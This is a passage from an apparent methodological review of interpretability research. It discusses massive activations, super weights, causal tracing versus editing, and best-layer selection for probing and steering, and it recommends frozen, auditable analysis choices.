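Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the search to one position in a vector. In Llama-3.2-1B, massive activations come from the MLP in the second layer, which receives a vector of 2,048 numbers for each token. For the first token of one random sequence, the value at position 894 was 8.8 and all the others were below 2 in absolute value. They then fed the MLP random vectors. The output contained massive activations when they put the largest value at position 894, but not when they put it at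 position 0 or 1742.

Comparing position 894 with only two of its 2,047 rivals would be a weak test, but they also used the MLP's weights to calculate, for every position, to what extent the effect of a very large value there would pass through a single column of the output weights. Position 894 scored highest, at 9.009 out of a possible 9.011, and the average was 2.908. The second-highest score would have been a more useful comparison than the average.

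They also changed this number in ten ordinary sentences. Normally, the first token received 89% of the attention in the next layer. Setting the number to −7.5 or below removed the massive activations and cut the first token's share to about 46%.

Removing a single weight can ruin a model. Yu and colleagues called such weights "super weights" but identified them from a single input. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine weights did so in every sample, while the next most frequent did so in 63%.

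Subramanian and colleagues then set to zero the super weights that Yu's team had listed. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and accuracy here is the share of four-option school science questions it answers correctly.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
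| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two of the largest weights in five other models and saw almost no effect. They conclude that the damage from removing super weights is not universal. But they chose the weights by size, whereas Yu's team had looked for activation spikes. The results show that a large weight isn't necessarily a super weight, but they don't establish whether those five models have any super weights.

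Exact claims work here because the winner's lead is much larger than the noise, but each claim applies to only one trained model. In the six models that Mao and colleagues examined, the critical position was 894, 310, 1395, 4626, 2 and 717. The family claim that the responsible MLP is near the start of the network did carry over. It was between the second and fifth layers in all six models, although Shi and colleagues' layer 7 falls outside that range.

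### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to change it, using 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J knew. The paper located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Causal tracing adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model loses the answer. It then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.

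The facts were edited with ROME, a method that rewrites one layer's MLP weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME's developers had picked layer 6 for GPT-J based on average tracing results. At that layer, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, though it should have been positive if tracing showed where to edit. At most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

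ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The 94.7% probably mostly reflects how badly edits worked at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

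Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so, so an edit at one layer could override information at another. They think tracing correctly finds where the model carries a fact, but that where to intervene to change it is a separate question.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit shows that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. They used probes to choose the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that best separated true answers from false ones in a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding a simple steering vector at those heads made the model more truthful. Doing the same at random heads worked much less well (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), so by the usual standard the random heads had failed as alternatives.

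Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random sets often did as well as the chosen set, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. They also tested 24 single heads picked at random, and five performed as well as the fine-tuned model, although none of the five had high probe accuracy. If that sample is representative, roughly 200 of the model's heads would match the fine-tuned model. A comparison with alternatives is therefore convincing only if each alternative gets an intervention as well designed as the winner's.

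Later work is divided on whether better localisation would help. *LACUNA* (2026) cites Hase and colleagues among the evidence that when editing and unlearning succeed, it isn't because they target the right parameters. It also points out that checking one localisation method against another is circular, since both could be wrong, and offers a testbed in which researchers know where the knowledge is. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), by contrast, reports that choosing individual neurons gave more successful edits, with less damage to unrelated facts, than methods based on causal tracing. That is a good reason to use the method, but given Wang and Veitch's result, successful edits are weak evidence that the model stores the facts in those neurons.

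### Best for what?

"Best layer" is meaningful only for a specified use. In Chameleon-7B, a probe could read the property equally well from every layer, but a single-layer intervention had its largest effect at layer 5.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared reading and steering emotion in three models that process text, sound and images. The best layer for probes ranged from 29% to 100% of the way through the network, and the best layer for steering ranged from 48% to 74%. Three depths picked at random would fall within a range as narrow as the steering one about 17% of the time, so the steering range is better treated as a family of settings to test on new models than as an architectural invariant, the paper's term for it.

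The paper's headline figure, a 26-fold difference in steering strength, compares settings that differ in the number of layers steered as well as their depth. Steering Qwen2.5-Omni-7B at four layers together raised the probability of joyful text by 0.549, while steering only at layer 27, the best layer for probes, raised it by 0.021. A fairer comparison is between layer 27 and a single earlier layer. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27, but with only 30 prompts the two confidence intervals overlap.

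The best layers for reading and steering differ in some models but not in others. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many tokens at once. In one of them, probes worked best at layer 8 and steering at layers 5 to 7. In another, the best layers for the two coincided, and steering moved the output by 90.8 percentage points at layers 8 to 10, compared with 38.8 at layers 5 to 7.

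Even at the same layer, two interventions can have different effects. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), pushing activations along a direction learned by a probe had no effect at any strength tested, whereas replacing the whole activation changed the model's behaviour, but only at particular layers.

Super weights show a similar difference between the weights a model depends on and those that are useful to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 top-ranked weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy fell from 60.6% to 26.3%, whereas training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64.2%. They had confirmed only two weights in that model as critical, so the result mostly concerns very large weights. They also ran the random control only once.

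### Freezing the choice before the test

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) sets out rules for claims about what a model uses. The study added a sentence to each multiple-choice question saying an expert had concluded that a certain wrong option was correct. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The study examined whether the model uses the cue again when it explains its answer.

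Eftekharizadeh divided 2,116 questions into 202 for development, 298 for selection and 1,616 for testing. Eftekharizadeh used the development questions to choose the layer whose activations best revealed which option the cue had named, and fixed that choice before looking at the effect of any intervention. Choosing a layer because an intervention works there, and then reporting that it works there, would not correct for having searched across layers.

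An earlier version of the measure assumed that one direction could represent every option, and it failed on held-out questions. Eftekharizadeh dropped both that version and the layer chosen with it. Under the new measure, that layer scored 0.004, where 1 is perfect. The layer chosen with the new measure scored 0.938 on the test questions. Researchers choose a layer by searching under a particular measure, so if they abandon the measure, they have no evidence left for the layer.

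Freezing the analysis also prevented a false positive. In a fourth model, removing the cue's direction had an effect of +0.0018 on the selection questions, and the interval excluded zero. On the test questions, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

The largest effect in Eftekharizadeh's study far exceeded that of a random direction with realistic geometry, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it. In the one result that passed the study's criterion, the real direction changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled one and about twelve times as much as the random one, so its larger effect could have come from the larger edit.

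Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that choosing a layer by how well it reveals the cue tends to find early layers, where the cue is most literally encoded, and may miss the layers that use it. A team could instead choose the layer by its intervention effect on one set of questions and test it on another, as in nested selection. The team would then need to choose the best layer for each control in the same way.

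Readers can check rules like these only if papers report enough detail. Lan and colleagues call for a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed results and criticisms of a finding at any time, and for guidelines based on those reviews. They also want a record of which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each new claim depends on. Then, if another layer turned out to score higher than layer 18, anyone could find the later studies that had relied on the original result. They warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct.

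For a search over settings, an auditable report would include:

- the whole search grid, including options the team tried and dropped
- which data the team used to choose the setting, which data it used to test it, and when it froze the choice
- the scores of the winner and the runner-up on new data, and the uncertainty in their difference
- the rule that defines any family, and how many settings it contains
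- the effect and size of each intervention, on rivals as well as on the winner

### Too vague, or harmless shorthand?

One objection to family claims is that they can't explain a mechanism, because a mechanism has parts that do particular things and "layers 16 to 22 carry the signal" doesn't identify any of them. This is a fair criticism when a paper offers such a sentence as its explanation. Mao and colleagues explain massive activations much better by naming one position and showing how the weights amplify it.

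A more exact location doesn't always bring a researcher closer to the mechanism. In Qwen3-4B, the massive activation stays in the residual stream after layer 7, and its size barely changes through the middle layers. A search for the layer where it is easiest to detect would find a long plateau, and the winner would be close to arbitrary. Naming that winner would be more precise than naming the plateau, but that layer only passes the activation along. Finding the layer that creates it requires a different kind of search.

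When the full layer curve appears next to the sentence, readers often understand "layer 18" as "around layer 18", and the shorthand does no harm. It can mislead people who reuse the number without the curve. Wang and colleagues say that researchers often use probe accuracy to choose where to steer. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, that would have led them to a layer where steering did no better than a random push. When Kamiński and colleagues added two datasets, one model's best layer moved by nine layers. Someone who had copied the earlier layer into a new experiment would have had no warning of this unless the original paper had also given the range.

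### Rewriting the toy team's finding

Suppose the toy team's first draft contains this summary:

> The model recognises its own errors at layer 18. Cosine distance is the best measure of this signal, with an AUROC of 0.87. This shows that the model checks its answers in its middle layers.

The AUROC of 0.87 is inflated by selection, and layer 21 won on the second sample. The team never compared cosine distance with the other metrics on new data, and correlation distance won in one of the five folds. The words "recognises" and "checks" imply that the model uses the signal, which would take an intervention to show. They also get the timing wrong, because the winning position is the last token of the prompt and the model can't check an answer it hasn't written yet.

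A version that the evidence supports is longer, but every sentence in it can be tested:

> Before the model answers a factual question, its activations at the last prompt token predict whether the answer will be wrong. We searched 640 combinations of layer, position and distance metric, and nested selection gave a held-out AUROC of 0.85. The selected layer varied across the five folds among 17, 18, 20 and 21. We then fixed layers 16 to 22 under cosine distance as a family. On a second sample of 1,000 answers from the same source, these layers averaged 0.85, compared with 0.70 at layer 12 and 0.77 at layer 28. We cannot rank the layers within the family. Our detector uses layer 18 and scored 0.85 on the second sample. We did not intervene on the activations, so we do not know whether the model uses this information.
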